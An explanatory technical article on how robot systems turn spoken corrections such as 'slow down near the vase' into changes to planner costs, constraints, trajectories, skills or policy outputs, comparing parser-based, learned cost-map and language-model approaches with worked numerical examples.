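# Turning natural-language corrections into robot cost and plan updates

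## What a robot planner optimises and what a spoken correction can change

A language correction is something a person says or types to change a robot's behaviour after seeing what it does or plans to do. For example, a robot arm might be carrying a full cup of coffee along a sideboard when its owner sees that its path runs past a vase and says "slow down near the vase". A program must then turn those words into a changed number, line of code or motor command. Engineers have put that change in several different places, and the choice of place largely determines how long the correction lasts, what kinds of sentence the robot can handle and how the result goes wrong.

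### How a planner scores a motion

A trajectory is the sequence of positions and speeds planned for a robot arm before it moves. *OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a list of waypoints, each with three coordinates and a speed. An arm can move a cup from one end of a sideboard to the other along endlessly many trajectories, so the planner, the program that searches among them, needs a computable way to rank them. It usually uses a cost function, a formula that gives every trajectory a number, with lower numbers being better. Many papers instead use a reward function, which is the same formula with the sign reversed.

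Engineers mostly build the cost out of features. A feature is a measurable property of the trajectory: how long it takes, how far the cup tilts, how close the gripper comes to the vase. Each feature has a weight, the number that sets how much it counts, and the cost is the weighted sum:

C(trajectory) = Σᵢ weightᵢ × featureᵢ(trajectory)

*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the cost in this form, summing each feature over all the states in the trajectory. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which describes a system called FLEX, uses the same sum, written as a reward. This kind of cost is usually called "linear" because it is linear in the weights, though the features themselves can be arbitrarily nonlinear functions of position and speed.

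Changing a weight can change which trajectory the planner picks. As a made-up example, suppose the cost has two features, duration in seconds and tilt on a scale from 0 to 10, with weights 1 and 2. A careful trajectory that takes 6 seconds and tilts the cup by 1 has a cost of 8. A brisk one that takes 4 seconds and tilts it by 4 has a cost of 12, so the planner picks the careful one. If the tilt weight drops to 0.5, the costs become 6.5 and 6, so the planner picks the brisk one and the arm speeds up without anyone editing the path.

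If the cost function adds a penalty for closeness to the vase at every time step, a slow pass beside the vase has a higher total cost than a fast one. Doubling the vase weight in response to "slow down near the vase" would then make the arm take a wider path or move faster where the owner wanted it slow. Raising the weight on speed would slow it everywhere. The correction requires a feature that measures speed *while close to the vase*, and the robot may not have one until some program adds it.

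Weights also permit trade-offs. However heavy the penalty for knocking the vase, a large enough saving elsewhere could in principle outweigh it. A constraint prevents this because the plan must satisfy it whatever the cost. An example is "gripper speed below 10 centimetres per second within 30 centimetres of the vase". *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects the states a robot must avoid into a "failure set", and a separate safety controller overrides the planner only when the robot is in danger of entering that set. Walls can be added in advance, but an expensive rug can't, because the robot's mapping software treats it as free floor until somebody objects to wheels on it.

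Two constraints can contradict each other and leave no permissible plan, whereas a cost can always rank the available plans. Researchers also use the word "constraint" loosely. For example, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, count "go slower" as a constraint but implement it as an extra cost term, which the planner can still trade off against the other terms.

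Many planners search repeatedly as the robot moves. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) uses one such method, model predictive control. The planner works out a sequence of actions, the robot carries out the first, and the planner searches again from wherever the robot has ended up. A changed weight therefore takes effect at the next step, in the middle of a motion, without restarting the task.

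A robot's cost can be wrong because what people want is complicated and hard to specify exactly, so the machine optimises an approximation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes this problem for artificial agents in general, and *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) adds that designers fit the approximation to the situations they had in mind, which may not have included a vase. The right weights also differ between users, and for one user between tasks and even days. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) builds this variation into its model of the person. A planner can therefore find the best trajectory by its own cost and still alarm the owner.

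### Instructions, corrections and pushes

An instruction such as "Carry the cup to the table" sets the task, while a correction such as "Slow down near the vase" presupposes a task and changes how the robot does it. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) handles the two separately. Its system keeps the instruction fixed and puts each new correction on top of a stack, and the user presses a button to remove the latest one once the robot has dealt with it. The user also steers the arm with a joystick, and the words change what the joystick does. Corrections are needed partly because a single instruction may not convey everything the speaker intends. *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (2018) had already started from this problem.

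The same words can be an instruction or a correction. If the owner had mentioned the vase before the arm started moving, the remark would have been part of the instruction. Because the owner spoke after watching the arm move, the remark carries more information: the speed was too high, and the rest of the motion was presumably acceptable. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, make this point with a driver who says "slow down near schools" and thereby accepts the car's lane and route. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* treats a correction as evidence of how the features the person cares about differ from those the robot currently uses.

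A correction system therefore has to record what the robot was doing and what people have already told it. Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023) observe in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* that "a bit more" is meaningless without the previous adjustment. Maurya and colleagues noticed that a second remark might refer to either the original trajectory or the adjusted one, and they ask the user to pick.

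The owner could instead have pushed the arm. A physical correction is a push, pull or joystick input that moves the robot off its planned path. Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm returns to its old plan as soon as the person lets go. Losey and colleagues treat the push as evidence about the weights, so a robot can learn from pushes as well as from words.

A push specifies exactly where and how much to correct the arm's motion, but a person braking the arm will probably also shift it sideways, and the force doesn't show whether they were worried about the vase, the coffee or someone standing nearby. The spoken correction names the vase but doesn't specify a speed. Speech also has a practical advantage, according to Sharma and colleagues, because pushing and joystick control usually take some expertise and the user's undivided attention.

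### Five places to make the change

According to *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), researchers have used verbal feedback to revise cost functions, actions and goals, policies, and the control that a person shares with a robot. Sorting corrections by what the program edits gives five categories, and the vase sentence can fit any of them.

A spoken correction can change the planner's cost or constraints. In the system of Sharma and colleagues, the planner minimises a task cost, which draws the arm towards its goal, plus a base cost for avoiding collisions and respecting joint limits. A correction adds another term. If the correction is something like "go slower" or "stay away from that", the term stays. If it names an intermediate goal, the system switches the task cost off until the robot gets there, then switches it back on. This second method suits cases where the cost was fine but the search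 got stuck, say behind an obstacle, because the correction is then only a hint about the route and doesn't need to be kept.

Reward code is the same mathematical object in a form that a language model can read and edit. Yu and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of terms, each of which penalises the gap between some quantity and a target. To set a robot's body height, for example, the term is the actual height minus the desired height. A language model writes the short program that fills in the targets and weights. For the vase, we would want a term for the gap between the gripper's speed and a gentle target speed, and a condition that turns the term on near the vase. Reward code overlaps with the first place, since in FLEX a language model writes the code for each new feature, and the result goes into an ordinary linear reward.

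The most literal way to apply the sentence is to edit the trajectory. A program finds the waypoints close to the vase and lowers their speeds without changing their positions. Maurya and colleagues have a language model write a new program of this kind for each remark. The costs and weights don't change, so tomorrow's trip past the vase starts from a new trajectory at the old speed.

Other robots use skills, which are reusable routines with parameters, such as "grasp from above" or "open the drawer". A program combines these skills to carry out a task. A correction may concern the order of the steps or a parameter within one of them, and Zha and colleagues use a language model to decide which. For example, "Slow down near the vase" would become a speed setting in the carrying routine, while "Move the vase first" would become a new step. Their system then stores what it extracts from the exchange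 for use on similar tasks.

The fifth place is for robots with no explicit cost to edit. A policy is a trained mapping from what the robot observes to what it does next, and a vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a sentence and outputs movements. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Weights or Skills?*, describe robot learning as splitting into two bets, one on policies of this kind and the other on agents that write and refine their own skill programs, so this is no marginal case. ("Weights" in their title means a network's trained parameters, which are a different thing from the weights in a cost.)

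*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy's parameters frozen and adds a small bias to its output actions. The corrections give a direction, a rough size and a time window, as in "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". The vase sentence fits this format badly. Someone would have to restate it as a slight backward push during the seconds when the arm passes the vase, and if the vase stood somewhere else the next day, the push would still come at the old time. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) instead corrects the policy using phrases it can already follow. According to the paper, this approach critically requires a low-level policy that responds properly to many distinct commands.

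| Place of the change | What the system edits | Does the change outlast the present motion? | What the robot must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost or constraints | A weight, a feature, an added cost term or a limit | Yes, until someone removes it; an intermediate goal lapses once the robot reaches it | A planner with an editable cost, and the vase's position |
| Reward code | The program that computes the score | Yes, while that program stays in use | Functions for building rewards, a language model that writes code, an optimiser |
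| Trajectory | Positions and speeds of waypoints | No | A starting trajectory and the positions of objects |
| Skill program | A step in the plan or a parameter of a skill | Only if the system stores it | Movement and perception functions to call |
| Policy's actions | The movements a trained policy outputs | A bias only when the system replays it; retraining makes a change last | A policy that already gets most of the task right |

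### From the sentence to the new motion

Whatever the correction changes, the system follows roughly the same sequence of steps: receive the sentence, ground it, choose what to edit, make the edit, replan, and check the result.

An arm moving at half a metre per second travels one metre during a two-second spoken correction, so it may have passed the vase before the speaker finishes. The correction will mostly help on the next trip, if the robot retains it until then, which is why the third column of the table matters.

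Grounding means linking words to the objects, places, directions and quantities they refer to. Here the system must determine which object is the vase, how near counts as near, and how slow is slow. To locate a named object, Santos and colleagues use a vision-language model to draw a box around it in the camera image, then use a depth measurement to map the box to an area of floor. For vague distances such as "a little bit", Zha and colleagues scale the movement to the size of the object concerned. The owner never mentioned a speed, so the value has to come from a default, a language model's guess or a second remark.

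In most systems, the builder decides in advance which places a correction can edit, and the software chooses only among those. One system chooses between a lasting cost term and a temporary goal, and another between the plan and a skill parameter, but none of the systems described above chooses among all five places. A correction that suits a different place still goes into an available one, and the result may be a poor approximation of what the speaker meant, as when the vase sentence has to become a timed push.

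After the edit, a planner searches again under the new cost or limits, a skill program runs with its new parameter, and a policy continues with the bias added. Checking varies most between systems. Sharma and colleagues' control loop has no separate test of an update; the person watches and can speak again. Maurya and colleagues can pass the edited trajectory through an optional module that brings it back within limits on workspace, obstacles and speed. They also show the user the old and new paths side by side, with an explanation of the code. These two checks catch different errors. For example, a trajectory that slows down beside the wrong vase breaks no limit, so only someone who knows which vase the owner meant will notice the mistake.

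## Translating a sentence into planner constraints and cost maps

The older correction systems change what the planner optimises. In the 2010s, parsers broke a sentence into phrases and matched each phrase to constraints that a programmer had already written. In 2022, a neural network used the sentence and a picture of the scene to produce a cost map, which assigns a cost to every location in the robot's workspace. General-purpose language and vision models have since taken over most of the language work in both designs, while the planner has changed much less.

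### Matching phrases to constraints

Early parsers for robot commands looked for the motion that best matched a verb phrase. They had to generate many candidate trajectories and score each one against the words, and the number of possible motions quickly became too large to handle. Tellex, Howard and Roy (2014), in *A natural language planner interface for mobile manipulators*, proposed inferring constraints from the words instead. A constraint defines a goal region or separates the states the robot may enter from those it may not. An ordinary trajectory planner then finds a motion that satisfies the constraints, so the language component never has to score trajectories. In their comparative experiments, this approach was more efficient without losing accuracy.

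Their model, the Distributed Correspondence Graph (DCG), starts from the sentence's parse tree, in which each phrase sits above the phrases that complete its meaning. Every phrase gets a list of candidate meanings, which may be objects, relations such as "the area around the vase", or constraints. The graph links each phrase to each of its candidates, and the program must set each link to yes or no. Constraints have three possible settings, according to Park, Jia and colleagues (2017) in *Efficient Generation of Motion Plans from Attribute-Based Natural Language Instructions*: active, inverted (the robot must do the opposite) or ignored.

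The probability of a complete set of links is a product with one factor per link:

P(links | sentence, scene) = Πᵢ Πⱼ p(linkᵢⱼ | phraseᵢ, candidateᵢⱼ, links of the phrases below i, scene)

Here i runs over the phrases and j over the candidates for each phrase. A trained statistical model computes each factor by adding up weighted clues, such as whether the phrase contains the word "vase" and whether the candidate object is a vase. The program then searches for the set of links whose factors have the highest product.

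One phrase can call for several constraints at once. "Carefully" might require a speed limit, a minimum distance and an upright cup. With 20 candidate constraints, there are 2²⁰ possible sets, just over a million. A DCG's factorisation lets it score each candidate separately once it has interpreted the phrases lower in the parse tree, so it makes 20 decisions for the phrase instead of comparing every set.

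As an example, consider the correction "stay away from the vase", given when a sideboard holds a vase and a bowl. In the parse tree, "the vase" is at the bottom, "from" is above it, and "stay away" is at the top. The probabilities below are made up, but the procedure follows the formula.

| Phrase | Candidate | Setting | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the vase" | The vase | Yes | 0.90 |
| "the vase" | The bowl | No | 0.95 |
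| "from" | Area around the vase | Yes | 0.90 |
| "from" | Area around the bowl | No | 0.98 |
| "stay away" | Gripper inside the vase's area | Inverted | 0.80 |
| "stay away" | Gripper inside the bowl's area | Ignored | 0.97 |

The product is about 0.59. If the rival reading "go to the vase" keeps every link except the fifth, which becomes active with a probability of 0.05, its product is about 0.04. A reading in which "the vase" means the bowl multiplies 0.10 by 0.05 at the first step, so its product can't exceed 0.005 however well the rest fits. The parser therefore passes the planner a single constraint to keep the gripper out of the area around the vase.

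"Slow down near the vase" is harder because it needs a candidate that combines a speed limit with an area, and the parser can only choose one if a programmer has put it on the list. If the list has only "low speed everywhere", the parser will probably choose that, and the arm will move slowly for the whole trip. The product also has no term for whether two chosen constraints can both hold. The parser may well select a pair that leaves no permissible path, and the first sign of this will be the planner returning nothing.

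Long candidate lists were a practical problem too, especially in homes. Howard, Chung and colleagues, in *Efficient Natural Language Interfaces for Assistive Robots*, describe statistical interpretation in complex domestic environments as computationally intensive and prone to error. Their remedy was a hierarchical version of the graph. *On the Performance of Hierarchical Distributed Correspondence* explains that the program runs inference twice, first to find which candidates are relevant to the sentence and then to search a smaller graph built from those. This made groundings composed of thousands of elements manageable, including for an unmanned ground vehicle given outdoor navigation instructions.

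Most of this work concerned instructions, but Broad, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators*, extended the DCG to correct an arm's motion in real time. Assistive arms are a sensible place to start because some of their users can't easily push the arm or work a joystick. Sharma and colleagues later objected that the system could ground a correction only in a hand-engineered set of optimisation constraints, a limitation shared by the whole family of methods. How much this matters depends on how varied people's corrections are. A well-chosen set may be enough for someone who mostly wants "slower", "higher" and "not so close".

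### Setting numbers as well as links

A yes-or-no link can't express "put it 20 cm to the left of the red block" unless "20 cm" happens to be on the list of candidates. Park and colleagues made this criticism of the earlier graphs and built a version that outputs numbers. Their Dynamic Grounding Graph has the same tree of phrases and links, with an extra variable at the top: a list of up to 22 real numbers that completely specifies the planner's cost. Five are weights, 16 give positions and orientations, and the last sets how quickly a repulsion fades with distance. The probability becomes

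P(numbers, links | sentence, scene) = p(numbers | meaning of the top phrase, scene) × Πᵢ p(links and meaning of phraseᵢ | phraseᵢ, phrases below, scene)

The first factor is a mixture of bell curves fitted to training examples, so the system can return values between those it has seen.

Each kind of remark has its own cost term. A target position adds a penalty on the squared distance between the gripper and the target. "Keep it upright" adds a penalty on the angle between the gripper's vertical axis and true vertical, and a remark about speed adds one on the difference between the gripper's velocity and a target velocity. For negation the system adds a repulsion cost,

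C_repulsion = ∫ exp(−c · ‖p(t) − p_r‖) dt

where p(t) is the gripper's position at time t, p_r is the place to avoid and c sets how fast the effect fades.

In the main demonstration, a Fetch robot with a seven-joint arm moved a soda can across a table with a thin book on it. The robot's noisy depth sensor didn't register the book as a separate obstacle, so planning alone would not have kept the can off it. As the arm neared the book, the person said "stop" and then "don't put it there". The parser grounded "there" in the gripper's current location and placed a repulsion source just below it, and the planner found another route. The "stop" probably mattered more than it seems to, because "there" means wherever the gripper is at that moment, and a late remark would put the repulsion in the wrong place.

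In one of Park and colleagues' published training examples for this sentence, the target position has a weight of 10, the repulsion has a weight of 3 and a fading constant of 10, and the source of the repulsion is about 5 cm from the target. If we assume the coordinates are in metres and ignore the other cost terms, the cost at the old target is about 1.75 per second. Sliding the can directly away from the source lowers the cost until the can is about 17 cm from the target, where the cost is about 0.6 per second. Beyond that, the target term raises the cost faster than the repulsion term lowers it. With a repulsion weight of 1, the can would settle only about 10 cm away, which could leave it on the edge of the book instead of beside it. The speaker doesn't choose this distance, which depends on weights that Park and colleagues set by hand in the program that generated their training data.

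So "don't put it there" remains a preference that other costs can outweigh, despite the name Dynamic Constraint Mapping. The only strict constraints in the optimisation are the joint limits. The vase sentence poses a different problem, because the speed cost applies to the whole trajectory and has no term for location. The system updates its numbers as the scene changes, so it could lower the target speed once the arm was close to the vase, but the planner couldn't account for the slow zone in advance.

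The tests were small. In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up one of two red objects, and the user could reject its choice with "don't pick up that one". The robot succeeded in 5 of 10 trials with 1,000 training samples, 9 with 3,000, and all 10 with 10,000 or more. The average time from the first command to completion fell from 23.5 seconds to 12.6 with the largest training set. Depending on the scenario, grounding took 16 to 73 milliseconds and planning took 93 to 482, so the arm could respond within about half a second of receiving the words, which is fast enough to correct a motion in progress. But the researchers used different training data for each scenario and wrote the sentences themselves, so the perfect score applies only to a familiar task in familiar phrasing. They also assumed perfect speech recognition and reported no separate success rate for sentences with stated distances,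 even though such sentences were the main argument for using numbers.

The parser handled new words by measuring their similarity to words it knew, using GloVe, a 2014 set of word vectors. Park and colleagues interpret a similarity near −1 as opposite meaning. But vectors of this type come from counts of which words appear together, and "left" and "right" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are usually close to each other. A parser that relies on this similarity could therefore confuse the two words in a correction.

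### Learning to draw the cost map

Sharma and colleagues wanted to avoid listing constraints at all. They trained a network to go from a sentence, a top-down camera image and the robot's position straight to a cost for every point in the image. The planner then minimises

C* = C_task + C_base + C_language

The first two terms are the task and base costs that the planner had before the correction. The third is the product of two images that the network generates, the cost map and a mask that marks each point as 1 or 0.

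The mask separates two kinds of correction. For "go to the left of the bottle" it traces a path, with ones along the route and zeros elsewhere. For "go slower" or "stay away from that" it is all ones, because the remark concerns the whole workspace. The system uses this difference to tell lasting constraints from goals: a mask of all ones means a constraint, and any other mask means a goal. If the robot already had a goal, the new one expires when the language cost at the robot's position drops below a small threshold. (The paper's pseudocode leaves the task cost in the sum until then. Its text, which switches that cost off, makes more sense, since the task cost is what got the robot stuck.)

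The map generated by the neural network determines whether a correction is permanent, and the system doesn't ask the speaker. "Go around the left of the vase" lapses as soon as the arm gets there, even if the owner meant it as a house rule, while "Stay away from the vase" never lapses. In the published algorithm, the network generates the map only once, when the person speaks. If someone later moves the vase from the sideboard to the kitchen, the arm will keep avoiding the place where the vase used to be.

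The network combines CLIP, a 2021 model trained to match images with captions, and a U-Net, a standard architecture for turning one image into another. CLIP encodes the words and the picture with its parameters frozen, and the U-Net learns to produce the maps. The training data came from 100 simulated scenes, each with two of four household objects: a cracker box, a bleach bottle, a can of Spam and a bottle of mustard. For goal sentences, the researchers ran a planner from ten start positions per scene and used its successful paths as demonstrations. They set the cost of each point on a path to its remaining distance to the goal and gave every point off the path a fixed high cost. They generated the sentences from templates that referred to each object in varied ways.

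The maps for the other sentences come from hand-written formulas. "Speed up" and "slow down" each correspond to a velocity map with the same value at every location. "Stay away from X" corresponds to a map of the negative distance to the object's centre, rescaled to run from 0 to 255. This weakens the claim that learned maps remove the need to design constraints, because people still designed the speed and avoidance constraints and the network learned to reproduce them.

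The formulas also limit what the corrections can mean. No training example has a speed that varies with place, so the closest thing the network has learned to "slow down near the vase" is slowing down everywhere. The avoidance formula has no radius, so it rewards every extra centimetre of distance, however far away the robot already is. If the task cost is distance to the goal and the two terms have equal scale, the goal is still a lowest-cost point, but every point beyond it on the straight line from the vase ties with it. If avoidance counts for even slightly more than the task, the lowest cost is at the far edge of the workspace and the robot will probably overshoot its goal. Park and colleagues' repulsion fades with distance, so it doesn't have this defect.

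### What the learned maps got right and wrong

The planner in these experiments looks only a short way ahead and can get caught in a local minimum, where every small step raises the cost even though a much better position exists elsewhere. An obstacle between the arm and its goal is enough to cause this. It happened in 6.4% of the simulated problems, which formed a "hard" set on which the planner by definition scored 0% without correction. The success rate on this set rose to 81% with one spoken correction and 93% with two. Across all problems, it rose from 94% with no correction to 98% with one and 99% with two.

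These are good results for corrections that tell the robot which way round to go. The robot had the exact coordinates of its goal, and the person correcting it could see the whole scene. Such a correction only has to get the arm moving in roughly the right direction, after which the original cost guides it to the goal. Success fell to 65% overall and 29% on the hard set when the robot had only a verbal description of the goal instead of coordinates. The 81% is therefore little evidence that the system understands a preference such as keeping clear of the vase.

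The breakdown by sentence type is more informative. It covers problems the planner could already solve, again with the goal given only in words. Overall success on these problems was 69%.

| Type of correction | All | Short paths | Medium paths | Long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster or slower | 100% | – | – | – |
| Simple direction ("go left") | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Stay away from an object | 95% | – | – | – |
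| Above an object | 77% | 86% | 83% | 40% |
| In front of an object | 76% | 83% | 50% | – |
| Below an object | 66% | 70% | 77% | 46% |
| Right of an object | 49% | 92% | 47% | 17% |
| Left of an object | 45% | 82% | 33% | 12% |
| Behind an object | 20% | 17% | 26% | 18% |

On short paths, the network reached the left of an object 82% of the time and the right 92%, so it must mostly have grounded both words correctly. But it couldn't draw a long unbroken route. The authors trace most failures to gaps in the mask or a few wrong pixels along the path, and both are more likely on a longer path. "Behind" failed at every length, possibly because its meaning depends on where the robot is as well as where the object is, although "in front of" has the same dependence and did much better.

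The corrections that succeeded almost every time also have the simplest maps. A speed change is one constant value and a stay-away map is a smooth slope around one point, so neither has to describe a route. For anyone choosing a method, the paper's most useful finding is probably that predicted cost maps suit corrections about how to move or what to avoid, and that long routes should be split into several short corrections. Sharma and colleagues suggest chaining corrections for the same reason. Even when a long route failed, its first part usually led towards the goal.

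Removing the sentence from the network's input reduced success from 69% to 4%, so the scenes alone didn't reveal the answer. Without the image, success was 33%, all from basic commands like "go left" and "speed up", and every sentence that named an object failed. Removing only the U-Net's image encoder also gave 33%, so CLIP's summary of the image didn't contain enough information about where objects were. Without the mask, success fell to 58% overall, and from 52% to 37% on sentences that referred to objects.

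The trained network then ran on a real Franka Panda arm. It succeeded with 17 of 20 new phrasings, in 15 of 15 trials with unfamiliar background clutter, and in 14 of 15 trials with known objects in new poses. When the sentence named an object outside the training set, it succeeded with only 4 of 10 (cups, a plate, a fork and a ketchup bottle). It failed with a screwdriver, a candle, a book, a banana, a pepper can and a pen. CLIP had certainly encountered bananas in its own training, so the failures presumably came from the small U-Net, which had learned to locate four objects.

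On the real arm, the planner checked for collisions with the table but not with the objects on it. It relied on the language cost to keep the arm clear of those objects, and the gripper was held at a fixed height and orientation close to the table. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but in a home, an incorrect cost map could cause the arm to break a vase that a separate collision check would have made it go around.

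### Choosing between a parser and a map

A parser's errors are easier to trace than a learned map's. An engineer can print the links, see that the parser linked "the vase" to the bowl with a probability of 0.6, and fix the clue or add training sentences. If a constraint is missing, the robot's response repeatedly fails to match certain remarks. An engineer can also display a learned map and immediately see a broken route or a low-cost patch in the wrong place, which is an advantage over a policy that outputs only motor commands. But the map doesn't show what caused the error, and the usual repair is more training data.

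In return, the map can handle corrections that nobody wrote a rule for. One correction in the paper, "go through the bottom of Spam", took the arm clear of some glass containers. People phrase corrections in ways no list anticipates, and 17 out of 20 on free phrasing is respectable for a network trained on templates. But the map was a two-dimensional, top-down picture at a fixed height, so it could not represent "lift it over the vase" or "tilt the cup less". The network could output extra maps for quantities such as force, as the authors note, but each would need its own training data.

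When a scene contained two identical objects that matched the name in the instruction, the network failed by drawing a path to each. A DCG has to set a link for each object, so the ambiguity appears as two similar probabilities, and a program could respond by asking the user which object is meant. In the cost map, the same ambiguity becomes two valid low-cost regions, and the planner will head for whichever is nearer. The robot may then move smoothly towards the wrong object without indicating that the instruction was ambiguous.

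Speed is harder to compare because Park and colleagues timed their parser, but Sharma and colleagues give no timings for their network. They do describe a loop that accepts feedback at every step of execution. Both generations of software need the complete sentence before they can start, and for a moving arm that wait may matter more than the computation time.

The parser's approach is still reasonable for a robot with a fixed set of jobs and a planner that accepts hard limits, particularly where someone must certify in advance everything a correction can change. Cost maps are better when corrections mostly concern places and the robot sees its workspace clearly. Neither approach suits corrections about the order of steps, or about a property that nobody has turned into a candidate or a map.

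### Three-dimensional maps from general-purpose models

*VoxPoser* (2023) also uses a cost map, but builds it without a specially trained network. A large language model infers from the sentence where the robot should go and what it should avoid, then writes code that queries a vision-language model for the positions of the objects. The code fills a three-dimensional grid with values, and a motion planner searches the grid for a dense sequence of gripper positions and orientations. The method needs no training on the task, and in principle it can handle any instructions and objects that the two models recognise.

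*VoxPoser* was designed to follow instructions, but its three-dimensional maps also help with corrections. The third dimension lets a map represent "over the vase". Because a program sets the values, it can assign low speeds only to the cells around the vase, which neither the constant speed maps nor the whole-trajectory speed cost could do. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, notes that *VoxPoser* updates its maps from new observations while the planner runs. If someone moves the vase, the high-cost region can move with it, and the fast planner can handle the new geometry without the system calling the slow language model again at every control step.

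Later systems often replace the full grid with something more compact. ReKep, which the survey describes alongside *VoxPoser*, has a vision-language model write constraints on a few tracked points, such as a spout and the rim of a cup. Like *VoxPoser*, it can respond to a changed scene without calling the language model again. According to the review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), OmniManip (2025) has a vision-language model describe how objects should interact, derives precise spatial constraints from that description, and uses one feedback loop for planning and another for execution. The same review describes methods that convert points on objects into optimisation costs for rigid, deformable and granular materials.

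By 2026, a general language model has replaced the parse tree and the hand-labelled sentences, a vision-language model finds the objects, and generated code or constraints have replaced the trained U-Net. The optimiser is still in use. *Towards Agentic Robots* lists *VoxPoser* and the more recent CoRAL as systems whose language component outputs a cost for an optimiser to minimise. It also lists systems that send language or a target to a learned policy, so the cost is now one of several interfaces.

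Choosing the numbers is still a weak point. To write "avoid the vase" into a grid, a language model must pick a radius and a penalty, just as Park and colleagues had to pick a repulsion weight (they used 3). The model has far more information about vases than their parser had, so its choices will usually be more sensible, but the owner still hasn't specified how close the robot may get.

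## Adding, removing and reweighting the features in a robot's cost

When a robot's cost is a weighted sum of features, a correction can mean that an existing feature should matter more, which calls for a new weight, or that the cost leaves out something that matters, which calls for a new feature. Changing the weights can't make up for a missing feature, and a system that tries will usually spoil something the speaker was happy with.

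### The vase sentence in numbers

As a made-up example, suppose the arm carries a cup 2 metres along the sideboard at a speed of v metres per second, and the planner minimises

cost per metre = 0.25/v + w·v²

The 0.25/v term penalises time, because each metre takes 1/v seconds. The other term penalises speed, and w is its weight. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

best speed = 0.5 / ∛w

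With w = 1, the arm travels at 0.5 m/s and the trip takes 4 seconds. The owner then says "slow down near the vase". If a program responds by raising w to 8, the speed halves and the trip takes 8 seconds, but the arm slows down along the empty end of the sideboard as well as near the vase. No other value of w would fix this, because the formula is the same for every metre of the path, so each value gives a single speed for the whole trip.

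The cost lacks a feature that measures v² only over the half-metre of path nearest the vase. If this feature has a weight of 7, the total weight on v² there is 8, and the arm covers that stretch at 0.25 m/s. It covers the rest at 0.5 m/s, so the trip takes 5 seconds, ignoring the time needed to brake and speed up again.

Raising the weight on distance to the vase doesn't help either. If the cost penalizes closeness per metre of path, the extra term doesn't depend on speed, so the path bends away from the vase and the speed stays at 0.5 m/s. If the cost penalizes each second spent close to the vase, the arm speeds up there. On an unchanged path, a penalty of 1.75 per second over the half-metre nearest the vase would raise the best speed there to 1 m/s.

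| Change to the cost | Speed near the vase | Speed elsewhere | Trip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (w = 1) | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 4 s |
| w = 2 | 0.40 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 5 s |
| w = 8 | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 8 s |
| New near-vase speed feature, weight 7 | 0.25 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 5 s |
| Same new feature, weight 124 | 0.10 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 8 s |
| Closeness charge of 1.75 per second | 1.00 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 3.5 s |

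Even with the right feature in place, "slower" doesn't specify how much to change its weight. Doubling w only reduces the speed to 0.40 m/s, because speed is inversely proportional to the cube root of w. Halving the speed takes a factor of 8, and reaching 0.10 m/s takes a factor of 125. These factors also depend on the form of the cost. If the speed term were w·v instead of w·v², a factor of 4 would halve the speed. When a language model doubles a weight in response to "a bit slower", the size of the effect is therefore a guess. It is safer to convert the correction into a target speed and solve for the weight (here w = 0.125/v³), or to plan with several weights and compare the resulting motions.

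### Mistaking a missing feature for a wrong weight

Researchers first studied this mistake in physical corrections. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a person who pushes an arm because she wants it further from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but it does have one for distance to the table, and her push happens to change that too. The usual learning rule is

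new weights = old weights − step size × (features after the push − features before it)

This update adjusts the weight of every known feature whose value changed. The robot infers that the person wanted the cup closer to the table and carries it lower from then on.

To limit unintended learning, the robot can compare the actual push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the arm nearer the table would push straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways, she probably has something else in mind, so the robot makes a smaller update. In a study with 12 people, this significantly reduced unintended learning when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and it made no significant difference when the robot had it. However, the method doesn't add the missing feature. If she was pushing the arm away from people and the robot has no feature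 for distance to people, she'll have to push again next time.

The test can also fail to detect a missing feature. If the wrong features explain a person's input fairly well, the missing one looks like slight noise. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes this as perhaps its biggest limitation.

A verbal correction makes a missing feature easier to identify because it often names what is missing. A program can compare "near the vase" with the robot's list of features and find none that involves a vase.

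### Asking a language model for the missing feature

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, also used a language model to supply features, but from demonstrations instead of spoken corrections. Their system, ALGAE, starts with two trajectories for the same scene, one demonstrated by a person and one the robot plans under its current reward. GPT-4o receives both trajectories, a description of the task and the existing features. It proposes one new feature that explains what the person did better, then writes code to compute it.

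The demonstrations then determine the weights through inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour probable. ALGAE assumes that

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σᵢ weightᵢ × featureᵢ(trajectory))

so people mostly demonstrate high-reward motions but sometimes do it imperfectly. If the robot's new plan still differs too much from the demonstration, the loop runs again and looks for another feature.

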